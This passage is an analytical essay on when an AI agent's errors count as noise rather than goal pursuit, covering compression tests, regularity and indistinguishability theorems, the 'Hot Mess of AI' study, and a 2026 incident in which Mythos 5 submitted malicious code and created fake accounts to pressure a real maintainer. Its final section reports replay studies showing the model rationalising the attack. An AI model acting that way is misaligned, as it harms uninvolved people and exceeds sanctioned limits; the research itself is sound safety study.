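Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability p. An opponent who knows p can always show the less likely side and win |2p − 1| dollars per round on average, which is zero only if p is one half. The matcher's choices must also be independent across rounds. A matcher who alternates between heads and tails shows each side half the time, but loses every round once the opponent notices.

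The best play against a clever opponent leaves a record with no pattern, and that lack of pattern serves the player's goal. Knowing the goal doesn't shorten a record of 1,000 rounds by even one bit, so measuring goal-directedness by bits saved gives a skilled player the same score as a tossed coin.

The difference appears when the stakes change. Suppose the matcher now wins three dollars if both coins show heads, while the other payments stay the same. If the matcher shows heads with probability p, its average winnings are 4p − 1 when the opponent shows heads and 1 − 2p when the opponent shows tails. The matcher guarantees the highest average by making these equal, which gives p = 1/3. A skilled matcher therefore shows heads less often after the prize for heads goes up, because the opponent now has more reason to avoid heads. A machine that merely tosses a coin shows heads as often as before.

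The purchasing agent could also have a reason to be unpredictable if it sometimes orders from the more expensive supplier as a test. Suppliers who could tell which orders were tests might take special care with those and neglect the rest. An engineer might therefore use a radioactive decay counter to choose the test orders, which would produce Residual A. A secure pseudorandom generator would work just as well against suppliers who can't break it.

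This goal explains why the agent misses about 10% of the time, but not why it missed on the 37th choice and hit on the 38th. So the analyst could still call the exact positions of the misses noise, but would be wrong to conclude that the misses serve no purpose.

### Choosing by usefulness

A pragmatist chooses among rival attributions according to their intended use. A manager who wants to forecast next year's spending can use "minimise cost" and ignore the 70 purchases from Harlow, since each cost at most 2% extra. A competitor deciding whether to undercut Harlow by 1% needs the extra clause. Dennett takes this view of Ella's interpreters, who he says can choose a pattern on "idiosyncratic pragmatic grounds".

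Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, holds that whether a pattern compresses some data is an objective fact, but which of several good compressions people choose depends on their goals and limitations. On this view, the manager and the competitor have each found a real pattern in the log.

The pragmatic answer works well for prediction. It is less satisfying when an auditor asks whether the agent favours Harlow. The manager can reply that the favouritism is too small to affect the budget, but this doesn't answer the auditor's question.

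### Looking for an inner cause

A realist would tell the auditor to look inside the agent. Dennett attributes a strong form of realism to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour also exists in the structures of the brain. On this account, a hidden process contains the pattern in pure form, and disturbances blur it before it reaches behaviour. Noise is whatever the disturbances add, and an observer can be wrong about which parts of the behaviour are noise.

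Sometimes inspecting the agent would settle the matter. If its code contains a list of preferred suppliers that includes Harlow, then the 70 purchases were not a malfunction.

Dennett replies that a clear pattern in behaviour need not have a clear pattern behind it. He illustrates this with two ways of printing his frames of black bars. One program prints perfect bars and then adds noise. The other starts with dots that are more often black around five evenly spaced positions, then repeatedly picks a narrow strip three dots high and turns the whole strip the colour of most of its dots. This gradually removes stray dots and leaves bars with fairly sharp edges, although the program never contained a perfect bar. A careful observer can tell the two kinds of frame apart, because the second process more often puts an edge slightly out of place. Dennett thinks it can still be rational to describe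 both as bars with some noise.

An agent that runs on a language model may be more like the second process. Perhaps no part of it corresponds to "favour Harlow when prices are close". Many small influences could instead add up to a slight pull towards Harlow, which changes the result only when the prices are close. Harlow's share of the purchases would then fall gradually as the price gap widens, rather than drop suddenly at 2% as it would under an explicit rule. Finding such a pull inside the agent would show that both attributions were approximations, and that neither separated goal from noise in a way that matched the mechanism.

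The philosopher David Lewis also resisted the idea of a deep tie. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he proposed six constraints on interpreting a person, such as treating the person as rational. He expected that no two radically different interpretations could satisfy all six perfectly. If someone did find such a pair, Lewis would conclude that a constraint was still missing, which makes his position very hard to refute.

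### Preferring the shortest description

Someone who trusts the shortest description can reply that serious ties hardly ever happen. In a letter to Dennett, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1986) supported this with an argument from cryptography. Claude Shannon had shown that a coded message is extremely unlikely to have two quite different sensible solutions when the key is much shorter than the information in the message. McCarthy thought that reasonably elaborate robots would likewise have only one interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals. Earlier, in *Comments on Dennett's The Abilities of Men and Machines* (1979), he had called it incredibly improbable that one could read an infant's activities as proofs of the theorems of arithmetic.

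The counting argument behind the compression test supports McCarthy. If an agent tossed a fair coin for each of 1,000 choices, the probability that at least one rule of up to 500 bits would match 900 or more of them is below one in 17 billion. Short goal attributions therefore almost never fit a log closely by accident.

But the argument excludes only very different rivals. Any two attributions with 100 misses each must agree on at least 800 of the 1,000 choices, and they can still disagree about the choices that matter most. McCarthy gives an example, the French sentence "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" (the prisoner is dead, he said nothing). He presents it as a message in a substitution cipher, where each letter stands for another, and leaves the reader to find a second solution. The letter *m* occurs only once, so *mort* could equally be *fort* (strong). The two solutions differ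 in only one of 30 letters, but that letter determines whether the prisoner is dead or alive.

McCarthy also allowed for ambiguity when a problem has some symmetry. Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite goals are an example, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Dennett came to use the cryptographic argument himself. According to *On the nature of purpose*, a summary of his letters to the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, he pointed out that it is hard to compose even a crossword with two complete solutions, and vastly harder to make two equally good programs that translate all human languages but disagree with each other. He still thought two interpretations could tie. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him in 2018 as saying that one interpretation sometimes turns out to be better in the end, "But don't count on it".

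Ranking descriptions by length also has a practical weakness, because it can only rank candidates that somebody has proposed. Gładziejewski illustrates the method with the string 0110111001101110 and three models of it. The shortest model writes 01101111 twice and corrects two errors, for a total of 10 bits if we ignore the instruction to repeat. Writing 01101110 twice gives the exact string and takes only 8 bits by the same count, but it wasn't among the three.

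A combined description can also do better than either Harlow or fast delivery, which are tied. It states both clauses, follows them where they agree, and treats the agent's behaviour as a coin toss where they don't. Listing the 20 shared misses among the 960 undisputed choices takes about 137 bits, and recording the 40 disputed choices takes another 40. The total of 177 bits is 61 fewer than either attribution needs for its own list. If the second clause takes 60 bits to state, the combined description saves only about 1 bit overall on 1,000 choices, but on 10,000 choices with the same proportions it saves about 620 bits on the list.

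Jones and Brown could combine their descriptions of Ella in the same way. Even if neither can predict which of them will be right the next time they disagree, each can learn to bet less when they do. Both would end up richer by using the combined description, but it wouldn't tell them which of Ella's acts were out of character.

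## Noise relative to a stated set of tests

An analyst can write down a finite list of tests, run them all on the purchasing agent's misses, and certify that none of them finds a pattern above a certain size. People can check this result, but it is weaker than certifying that the misses have no pattern at all, which nobody can do. Martin-Löf's universal test combines every test that a program can carry out, so nobody can ever finish running it.

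### Test classes and tolerance

A test class is a stated set of tests. Each test f takes the record of a choice x, including its number in the log, the two prices and the sellers' names, and returns a number between −1 and 1. The test must not use whether the agent hit or missed on that choice. Most useful tests return 1 if the choice belongs to some group, such as every tenth choice, and 0 if it doesn't.

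Let g(x) be 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and let h(x) be the probability of a miss under the noise model. The correlation of a test with the noise model's errors is the average of

f(x) × (g(x) − h(x))

over all choices. The residual is uncorrelated with the test class, within a tolerance e, if this average lies between −e and e for every test in the class.

For a test that picks out a group, the correlation is the number of misses in the group minus the number the noise model predicts, divided by the length of the log. For example, the agent that favours Harlow when prices are close misses in 70 of the 80 choices where Harlow is slightly more expensive. A 10% miss rate predicts 8 misses there, so the correlation over the full log of 1,000 choices is (70 − 8)/1,000 = 0.062, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.05.

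A tolerance hides patterns in small groups. The noise model predicts one miss among the agent's ten largest purchases. If the agent missed on all ten, the surplus would be nine, but the correlation would be only 0.009, even if those ten purchases cost more than all the others together. An analyst who cares about money can weight each choice by its price before taking the average, and the theorem below still holds.

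### The regularity theorem

When a residual fails a test, the analyst can use that test to improve the noise model. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009) proved in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* that a small number of such improvements is always enough. Their theorem is named after Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a result in graph theory that any large, dense network can be split into a few parts between which the links look randomly placed.

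One of their proofs is an algorithm. For the purchasing agent it runs as follows.

1. Start from the goal attribution and its noise model, which predict a miss with probability h(x) = 0.1 on every choice.
2. Look for a test f in the class whose correlation with the errors is above e. If a test has a correlation below −e, use −f instead.
3. If there is such a test, replace h with h + e × f. Cut off any values above 1 or below 0, and return to step 2.
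4. If there is no such test, stop.

The algorithm has to stop because each correction lowers the squared error, which is the average of (g − h)². After a correction, the new squared error is

average of (g − h − ef)² = average of (g − h)² − 2e × average of f(g − h) + e² × average of f².

The algorithm picked f because the average of f(g − h) is above e, so the middle term takes away more than 2e². The last term adds at most e², because f² is never above 1. Each correction therefore lowers the squared error by more than e². Cutting off values outside the range from 0 to 1 can only help, because g is always 0 or 1. (Trevisan and colleagues cut off a running total instead, which needs a longer proof.)

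The squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so there are at most 1/e² corrections, or 400 for e = 0.05. The purchasing agent's 10% miss rate gives a starting squared error of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, which allows at most 36 corrections.

This limit doesn't depend on how complicated the agent is or how many tests the class contains. A larger class only makes the search in step 2 longer.

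### The algorithm on the three residuals

Suppose the analyst's class has 1,000 tests and the tolerance is 0.05. Of these tests, 990 are periodic rules such as "every seventh choice, starting with the third", one for each possible starting point of each period from 1 to 44. The other ten concern prices and sellers. The class has no test for pseudorandom generators.

On Residual A, whose misses come from radioactive decay, the algorithm almost certainly stops at once and leaves the noise model unchanged. Chance produces some correlations, but the strongest of the 1,000 will typically be around 0.01.

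On Residual B, the rule "every tenth choice, starting with the tenth" picks out 100 misses where the noise model predicts 10, a correlation of 0.09. The algorithm raises the predicted miss rate for these choices by 5 percentage points at a time. After eight corrections, the predicted rate is 50% and the correlation has fallen to the tolerance of 0.05, so the algorithm stops. The improved model still predicts a 50% miss rate for choices where the agent always misses.

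A variant of step 3 does much better by closing the whole gap at once. The first correction raises the prediction to 100% on every tenth choice. The model now predicts 190 misses in total, which is 90 too high for the rule with period 1, which includes every choice. The second correction lowers all predictions by 9 percentage points, leaving 91% on every tenth choice and 1% elsewhere. Together, the two corrections reduce the squared error from 0.09 to 0.0009.

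Residual C, which comes from a pseudorandom generator with a 32-bit seed, gives the same result as A. The periodic rules detect no pattern, and the algorithm returns the original noise model. But the analyst could add a test for each of the 4.3 billion seeds that returns 1 wherever the generator would place a miss with that seed. The test for the correct seed would have a correlation of 0.09. The misses in C are therefore noise relative to the original class of tests but not relative to the larger one.

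A noise model can pass the tests without being close to the truth. In C, the generator settles every choice in advance, so a prediction of 10% is wrong each time. According to Trevisan and colleagues, the theorem guarantees that no test in the class can tell the cases where the prediction is too high from those where it is too low. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, make the related point that a large squared error doesn't show whether the world is random or is deterministic but too complex for the models tried.

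### Outcome indistinguishability

Computer scientists later restated the same requirement as a game, which makes it easier to ask what an auditor should be allowed to see. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive five years. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes simulated from the program's predictions. If the board can't tell which it has, the predictions pass the audit.

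Formally, a distinguisher is a procedure A that reads a case and an outcome and answers 1 or 0. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class of distinguishers if, for every A in the class,

| Pr[A(case, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[A(case, simulated outcome) = 1] | ≤ e.

For the purchasing agent, the predictor is the noise model. Any test that picks out a group of choices becomes a distinguisher that outputs 1 when a choice is both in the group and a miss. The difference between the two probabilities equals the correlation defined above.

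Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to the predictor. In the table, s is the size of the largest distinguisher, q is the number of queries it may make, d is the length of a patient's file in bits, and c is a constant. The sizes omit constant factors. The last row assumes that the distinguishers' size is at most some fixed power of the combined length of the file and the program.

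| Level | What the board can use | Size of predictor that is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Files and outcomes | s/e² |
| Sample access | The program's prediction for each patient as well | s/e² |
| Oracle access | Answers from the program about any other patient | s × q^(c/e²) |
| Code access | The program's full code | d^(2^(c/e²)) |

Dwork and Tankala note in *Supersimulators* (2025) that the no-access level corresponds to the regularity theorem. Sample access corresponds to a stricter condition called multicalibration. Predictions are calibrated if, among the cases given a 20% probability, about 20% turn out positive. They are multicalibrated if this also holds within every group in a stated collection.

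An auditor who sees a noise model's predictions can catch errors that the tests alone would not. Suppose a complicated model sorts the agent's choices into two equal halves and predicts a miss rate of 20% in one and 0% in the other, but a bug swaps the halves. If no test in the class comes close to separating the halves, every test finds the expected number of misses. The auditor can still detect the error, because the choices marked 20% contain no misses.

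The levels make no difference for the simple noise model with a 10% miss rate everywhere, because its predictions and code contain nothing unexpected. They matter when the predictor is a large program, such as a neural network trained on past misses. Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors of such programs, including those that courts use to assess risk, should at least be able to query them. With the same computing power, an auditor who can query a program may be able to run much stronger tests than one who has only its past predictions.

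The steep growth in the last two rows may be unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues proved that oracle access requires predictors of size about d^(c/e), assuming that counting cliques (groups of points in a network that are all linked to each other) is as hard as it seems. A weaker version of their result rests on the milder assumption that some problems a computer can solve with little memory have no fast randomised solution.

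A noise model can pass tests more powerful than itself. Trevisan and colleagues had shown that, for any given size, there is a function for which every predictor of that size fails a somewhat larger test. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, avoid this limit by letting the size depend on the function, and they call the resulting predictors supersimulators. For a tolerance of 0.1, every yes-or-no function of n bits has a predictor of some size s that passes all tests of size up to s¹⁰⁰. But s may be as large as n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰, so nobody could build most of these predictors. The theorem still shows that a model can pass very powerful tests and be wrong about how the outcomes arise.

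### How much data the tests need

The correlations in a log are only estimates of the correlations in the agent's behaviour generally. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off they can be. For n independent values between −1 and 1, the probability that their average differs from its expected value by e or more is at most

2 × exp(−ne²/2).

With 1,000 tests, the probability that at least one estimate is off by that much is at most 1,000 times this figure. To keep it below 5%, the analyst needs

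n ≥ (2/e²) × ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05).

For e = 0.05 this is 800 × 10.6, or about 8,500 choices.

The agent's log of 1,000 choices is far too short by this standard. It determines the correlations only to within 0.15, and the largest correlation any group could have at a 10% miss rate is 0.09. But Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of choices needed because it doesn't account for how rare misses are. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, requires only about 900 choices if the true miss rate is 10%.

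Adding tests requires little extra data, because the number of choices required grows only logarithmically with the number of tests. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million tests require about 14,000 choices, and a separate test for every seed of C's generator requires about 20,700. Reducing the tolerance requires much more data. To detect the agent's misses on its ten largest purchases without weighting by price, the analyst would need a tolerance of about 0.005, which requires about 850,000 choices.

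The calculation is valid only if the analyst fixes the tests before seeing the log, or collects new data for any test that the log suggested. The choices must also be independent. If misses come in runs of ten, perhaps because a price feed fails for an hour at a time, 8,500 choices may provide only as much evidence as about 850 independent ones.

Fitting an improved noise model can take more data than checking a fixed one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a multicalibrated predictor with error at most e needs about 1/e³ observations when the number of groups may grow as e shrinks. Plain calibration needs only about 1/e², which is 20 times fewer when e = 0.05.

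### Who chooses the tests

The investigator chooses the test class and may leave out the pattern that matters, as the analyst with 990 periodic rules did with C. A company that sells purchasing agents would also have a motive to choose tests that its product passes.

Including every possible test would not solve the problem, because one of the tests would pick out exactly the misses, as with von Mises's selection rules. Even Residual A, with a correlation of 0.09, would then fail.

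The tests therefore have to be restricted, and it is reasonable to restrict them to simple ones. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which deals with predictions about people, suggests using groups that a simple program can identify, such as those defined by a combination of four attributes. It excludes arbitrary groups because describing one can take as many bits as there are people. If the purchasing log records 20 yes-or-no attributes for each choice, there are 77,520 combinations of four attribute values, and about 12,000 choices are enough to test them all. These tests would detect many preferences that nobody thought to look for, but they would still miss the generator in C.

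The better reply to the objection is that stating the class lets other people find flaws in it, which they could not do if told only that the misses look random. For example, 819 of the 990 periodic rules, those with a period of 19 or more, could never exceed the tolerance on a log of 1,000 choices. Each selects at most 53 choices, so the correlation would be below 0.05 even if the agent missed on every one. Anyone who reads the list can therefore work out that fewer than 200 of the class's 1,000 tests could fail.

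Critics can also add tests, or add information to the record, such as suppliers' names. Dwork and colleagues describe how to continue the algorithm from the current predictor when this happens. The argument about squared error still applies, so the number of corrections is still limited. For the purchasing agent, with its squared error of 0.09 and a tolerance of 0.05, all critics together can find at most 36 tests that require a correction, however many they try.

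Researchers already combine chosen groups with an automatic search when they correct language models' scores. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) studies AI models that compare two answers and give a confidence score that one is better. Its method searches the model's internal representation of the answers for biased groups, and researchers can also supply groups they already suspect. Supplying these directly can reduce the remaining error, because the representation may encode them only weakly.

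But nobody can know that the class is now large enough. *Scaffolding Sets* (2021) tries to learn a small collection of groups that would force a multicalibrated predictor to be accurate, and concludes that it is generally impossible to guarantee or even detect success. Giving every case its own group trivially forces accuracy. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) points out that a multicalibrated predictor must then be the best possible one. For the purchasing agent, this would mean estimating a separate miss rate for each choice, though the agent makes each choice only once.

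### Wording a claim of noise

A defensible claim of noise therefore names the goal attribution, the noise model, the log, the test class, the tolerance and the level of confidence. It also says when the analyst chose the tests and mentions any obvious ones that are missing. The tolerance has to allow for both the correlations in the log and the sampling error. For the agent behind Residual C, on a longer log of 8,500 choices, the claim might read:

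The agent usually takes the cheaper offer. The noise model treats its misses as independent, with a 10% probability of a miss at each choice. Before opening the log, the analyst listed 1,000 tests, which anyone can inspect: 990 periodic rules and ten rules about prices and sellers. Across 8,500 choices, no test had a correlation above 0.01 with the noise model's errors. If the choices are independent and conditions stay the same, the analyst can be 95% confident that no listed test has a true correlation above 0.06. The misses are noise relative to this list and this tolerance, but the list does not include tests for pseudorandom generators.

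## What the evidence on AI errors shows when errors are called noise

An analyst with a single log can't see what the agent would have done if it had faced the same choices again, but researchers with access to the system can find out by running it many times. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs to ask whether AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by taking actions that further no goal at all. They found that errors vary more from run to run when the systems reason for longer. Their evidence is good, but errors that vary can still have a pattern.

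The title comes from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), which described people as "a hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour and argued that AI systems might also fail by pursuing no consistent goal.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues split a system's error into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how widely its individual answers spread around that average. Then

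error = bias² + variance,

and the error-incoherence of a set of questions is the total variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the system makes the same errors in every run, and 1 if its average answers are right and all its errors come from the spread.

Software tasks give the simplest case. A unit test is an automatic check of one part of a program. Score a run 0 if its program passes the test and 1 if it fails, and suppose that a proportion q of the runs fail. The average squared error is q. The average score is also q, so bias² is q² and the variance is q − q². Therefore

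error-incoherence = (q − q²) / q = 1 − q.

The same formula applies to the purchasing agent if a hit scores 0 and a miss scores 1. When a decay counter triggers the misses, as in Residual A, each choice is a miss in 10% of replays, so the error-incoherence is 90%.

For multiple-choice questions, the main measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared error. This divergence is the number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from one distribution with a code designed for another. Bias is the divergence between the right answer and the model's average prediction, and variance is the average divergence between the average prediction and the individual predictions. Squared error gave similar results.

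### Longer reasoning, larger models and averaging

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they included a few solved examples with each question, using ten random sets of examples and collecting three answers for each set.

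| Task | What changes between runs | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | Sampling seed and examples | The right option |
| MMLU (general knowledge questions) | Sampling seed and examples | The right option |
| SWE-bench (500 software repairs) | Sampling seed | Passing every unit test |
| Safety questions with options | Sampling seed | The option labelled as safe |
| Open-ended safety questions | Sampling seed | None |
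| Synthetic optimiser | Starting point | The lowest point of a function |

The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence was also higher in runs with more actions.

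The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, and the rise was noisy. Error-incoherence can rise while variance falls if bias² falls by a larger proportion. For example, if bias² drops from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.06, the system becomes more consistent, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%.

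Two further experiments linked greater size or intelligence with more incoherence. In one, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The other was Sohl-Dickstein's earlier survey, in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the survey asked how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour, and an entity could behave identically in every run without any simple goal that explains it.

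The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to one over the group size, while the bias stayed the same. A company could apply this to the purchasing agent by running five copies on each choice and following the majority. If each copy misses independently 10% of the time, the majority misses about 0.9% of the time. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't return to an earlier state and try again.

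"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that advanced AI systems may sometimes cause industrial accidents, but are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal". It argues that this makes it relatively more important to study training that rewards the wrong thing.

### Errors that vary but have a pattern

A patternless residual and one with a simple rule can have the same error-incoherence. Here are five versions of the purchasing agent, each replayed many times on the same 1,000 choices. Each misses 10% of the time overall.

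| How the agent misses | Error-incoherence | What would predict the misses |
|---|---|---|
| A decay counter triggers them | 90% | Nothing |
| It misses on every tenth choice, starting from a random point in each run | 90% | The first miss of the run |
| A pseudorandom generator places them, with a new seed for each run | 90% | The seed |
| It always takes the more expensive offer when its instructions mention quality, as one version in ten does | 90% | The instructions |
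| It misses on the same 100 haphazardly scattered choices in every run | 0% | A list from an earlier run |

The second agent is as regular as Residual B, and anyone who has seen its first miss can predict the rest. But the calculation treats each choice separately and doesn't compare successive misses in a run. Averaging doesn't reveal the regularity either, because five copies of this agent that started counting at independent random points would outvote each other's misses just as well as five copies with decay counters.

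The last agent shows that bias doesn't imply a goal. Its errors are perfectly consistent, but they might come from 100 wrong entries in a price database. Listing them takes about 464 bits, the same as for Residual A.

Variance doesn't rule out a goal either. An agent that places test orders at random so that suppliers can't recognise them would score 90%, even though the randomness serves its goal. Similarly, in subliminal learning, a teacher model's lists of numbers differ from sample to sample but still carry its preference for owls or cats.

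Rare misconduct gets a high error-incoherence score whatever its cause, because under the formula above, an act that occurs in fewer than half of the runs counts as mostly variance. If an agent sabotages its task in one run out of ten, always in the same way and for the same purpose, its score is 90%, the same as for an agent that breaks down at random equally often.

### Prompts, starting points and embeddings

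On GPQA and MMLU, some of the measured variance may depend systematically on the prompt. If a model always answered correctly after five of the ten sets of examples and always chose the same wrong option after the other five, it would score 50% on squared error. But anyone who knew which examples it had seen could predict every answer.

For squared error, a standard formula separates the two sources:

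variance = average variance within a prompt + variance of the averages between prompts.

The first term measures how much answers change when only the sampling seed changes, and it is zero for the model just described. The second measures how much answers depend on the examples.

Hägele and colleagues counted the questions on which the majority answer changed across ten sets of examples. But with only three answers per set, majorities often change by chance. Suppose a model ignores the examples, gives its usual answer 90% of the time and otherwise always gives the same alternative. On about a quarter of the questions, at least one of the ten majorities would still differ from the others. A better test would check whether two answers given after the same examples agree more often than two answers given after different ones. The researchers have published their data, so others could run this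 test.

The SWE-bench runs differed only in sampling, so differences in prompts can't explain the result. This makes it the strongest evidence that the same model makes different errors on the same task. Even this variation is noise only to an observer who lacks the model's weights or the sampling seed.

During the tests in the synthetic experiment, the networks always chose the most probable next digit instead of sampling at random, so the same starting point always led to the same path. All the variance came from the choice of 4,096 starting points. Given the network and the starting points, a short program can print every path. If the starting points lie evenly around the lowest point of the function, the error of a network that never moved would also count as almost entirely variance, because its final positions would average to the right answer.

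The open-ended safety questions have no target, so researchers can't calculate a bias for them. Hägele and colleagues instead used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then measured how far the answers to each question lay from their average. This variance mostly rose as the reasoning got longer. But the measure depends on which answers the embedding model places close together, much as the length of a description depends on the language used. Two answers could lie far apart because of their wording while recommending the same action.

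The multiple-choice safety questions do have a target, but the detailed plots for them omit question sets with no noticeable trend, so the plots can't show how common the trend is.

### Criticism of the study

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They didn't investigate why error-incoherence rises, and they chose tasks with clear targets because bias has no meaning without one. They also believe that the models were trained to do what people wanted on these tasks. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve. Exam questions and software repairs also give a model little opportunity to pursue a rival goal, so the small share of bias in its errors on these tasks is weak evidence about situations that give it more opportunity.

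In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM argues that the paper's definition of incoherence makes its headline result uninteresting. Under that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as highly incoherent even though it is almost perfect, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. RobertM also objects that the paper assumes away deceptive systems that hide their real aims.

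The researchers who wrote the paper replied in the comments that a schemer would produce mostly bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome its makers don't want. This is true only of a schemer that acts in most runs on the same task. One that acts rarely, or only after certain prompts, could produce mostly variance.

The authors conceded that "coherence" had misled readers, and one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. In the same reply, that author distinguished this property from correlation between errors within a single run, which the study didn't measure. The authors also revised a blog summary that had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" where its conference abstract has "incoherence".

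The two sides still disagree about how far the results extend. RobertM thinks they provide approximately no evidence about superintelligent systems. The authors answer that measured trends in AI have often continued from small systems to large ones, and that they trust such trends more than thought experiments. This is a reasonable defence of measuring, but the trend with model size is itself doubtful. The survey and the synthetic optimiser link size or intelligence with incoherence most clearly, but neither measured how a language model's answers vary between runs.

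Other critics question how the main experiment was interpreted. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experimental results are also consistent with other conclusions. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer reasoning, but argues that the paper's single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, a test for one kind might find a pattern that the combined measure hides.

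The study supports calling these models' errors noise in a modest sense. On tasks that call for long reasoning, the errors vary considerably between runs, and averaging can remove much of that variation. The study doesn't test whether the errors depend on the examples in the prompt, whether one error in a run predicts the next, or whether the variation serves a goal.

### Replays of an attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether one model's misconduct was related to a specific feature. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the misconduct. In July 2026, the institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model attacked people uninvolved in the test. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting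 the code.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. If we treat these as repeated runs of one task, with no unsanctioned action as the target, the error-incoherence is 1 − 9/43, or 79%, so on this measure the misconduct looks mostly like noise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, asked whether the attack depended on what the model knew about its target. They worked from the run that contained the attack:

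1. They went back to the moment before the model submitted the malicious code and had its work so far condensed into a summary, as AI agents routinely do during long tasks.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary, 25 times for each number of clarifications they tried. Another AI model simulated the replies of its tools, so nobody could come to harm.
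4. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four clarifications, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But its conduct did not change, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only three of 25 runs. If that section had no effect, the probability of so large a drop would be about one in 39 billion.

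Finding no effect of the clarifications doesn't make the attacks random. Attacks occurred in all 25 runs, which implies a true rate of at least 89% with 95% confidence, so there was hardly any variation to explain. The clarifications also changed the model's answers, so it had evidently processed them.

Error-incoherence is zero in these 25 runs, compared with 79% in the original 43. The two figures don't measure quite the same conduct, because the 43 runs included other unsanctioned actions. Still, they show how much the measure depends on where a replay starts. An act that seems erratic over whole runs may be almost certain once the system reaches a particular point.

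The model's reasoning errors also had a direction. When the researchers asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid reason, all favouring the conclusion that would permit the attack. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by the aim of completing the task.

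The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was a real person. Since the facts supported that conclusion, even an unbiased reasoner's bad arguments would tend to favor the view that the maintainer was simulated. Replays with a simulated maintainer would help to distinguish bias from unbiased error. But Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models, which makes simple incompetence a poor explanation.

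A larger experiment with 100 simulated scenarios suggests that some of the variation between runs has an identifiable cause too. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. Its written reasoning may not reveal what stopped it, but an analyst could test this explanation using a record of the obstacles in each scenario.

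These results count against calling the attacks random malfunctions. The attack rate barely changed with facts about the victim but fell sharply after an explicit prohibition, and the model's bad arguments favoured continuing. The attacks are deviations if the model's goal is to complete the task within its limits, but most of them fit the goal of completing it by any route not explicitly forbidden.

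Even the second attribution doesn't explain the three attacks that happened despite the prohibition. Those 25 runs all began from summaries with the same prohibition, but differed in the model's sampling and the simulated replies. The three attacks could be noise relative to everything the researchers recorded, but three cases are too few to test this.
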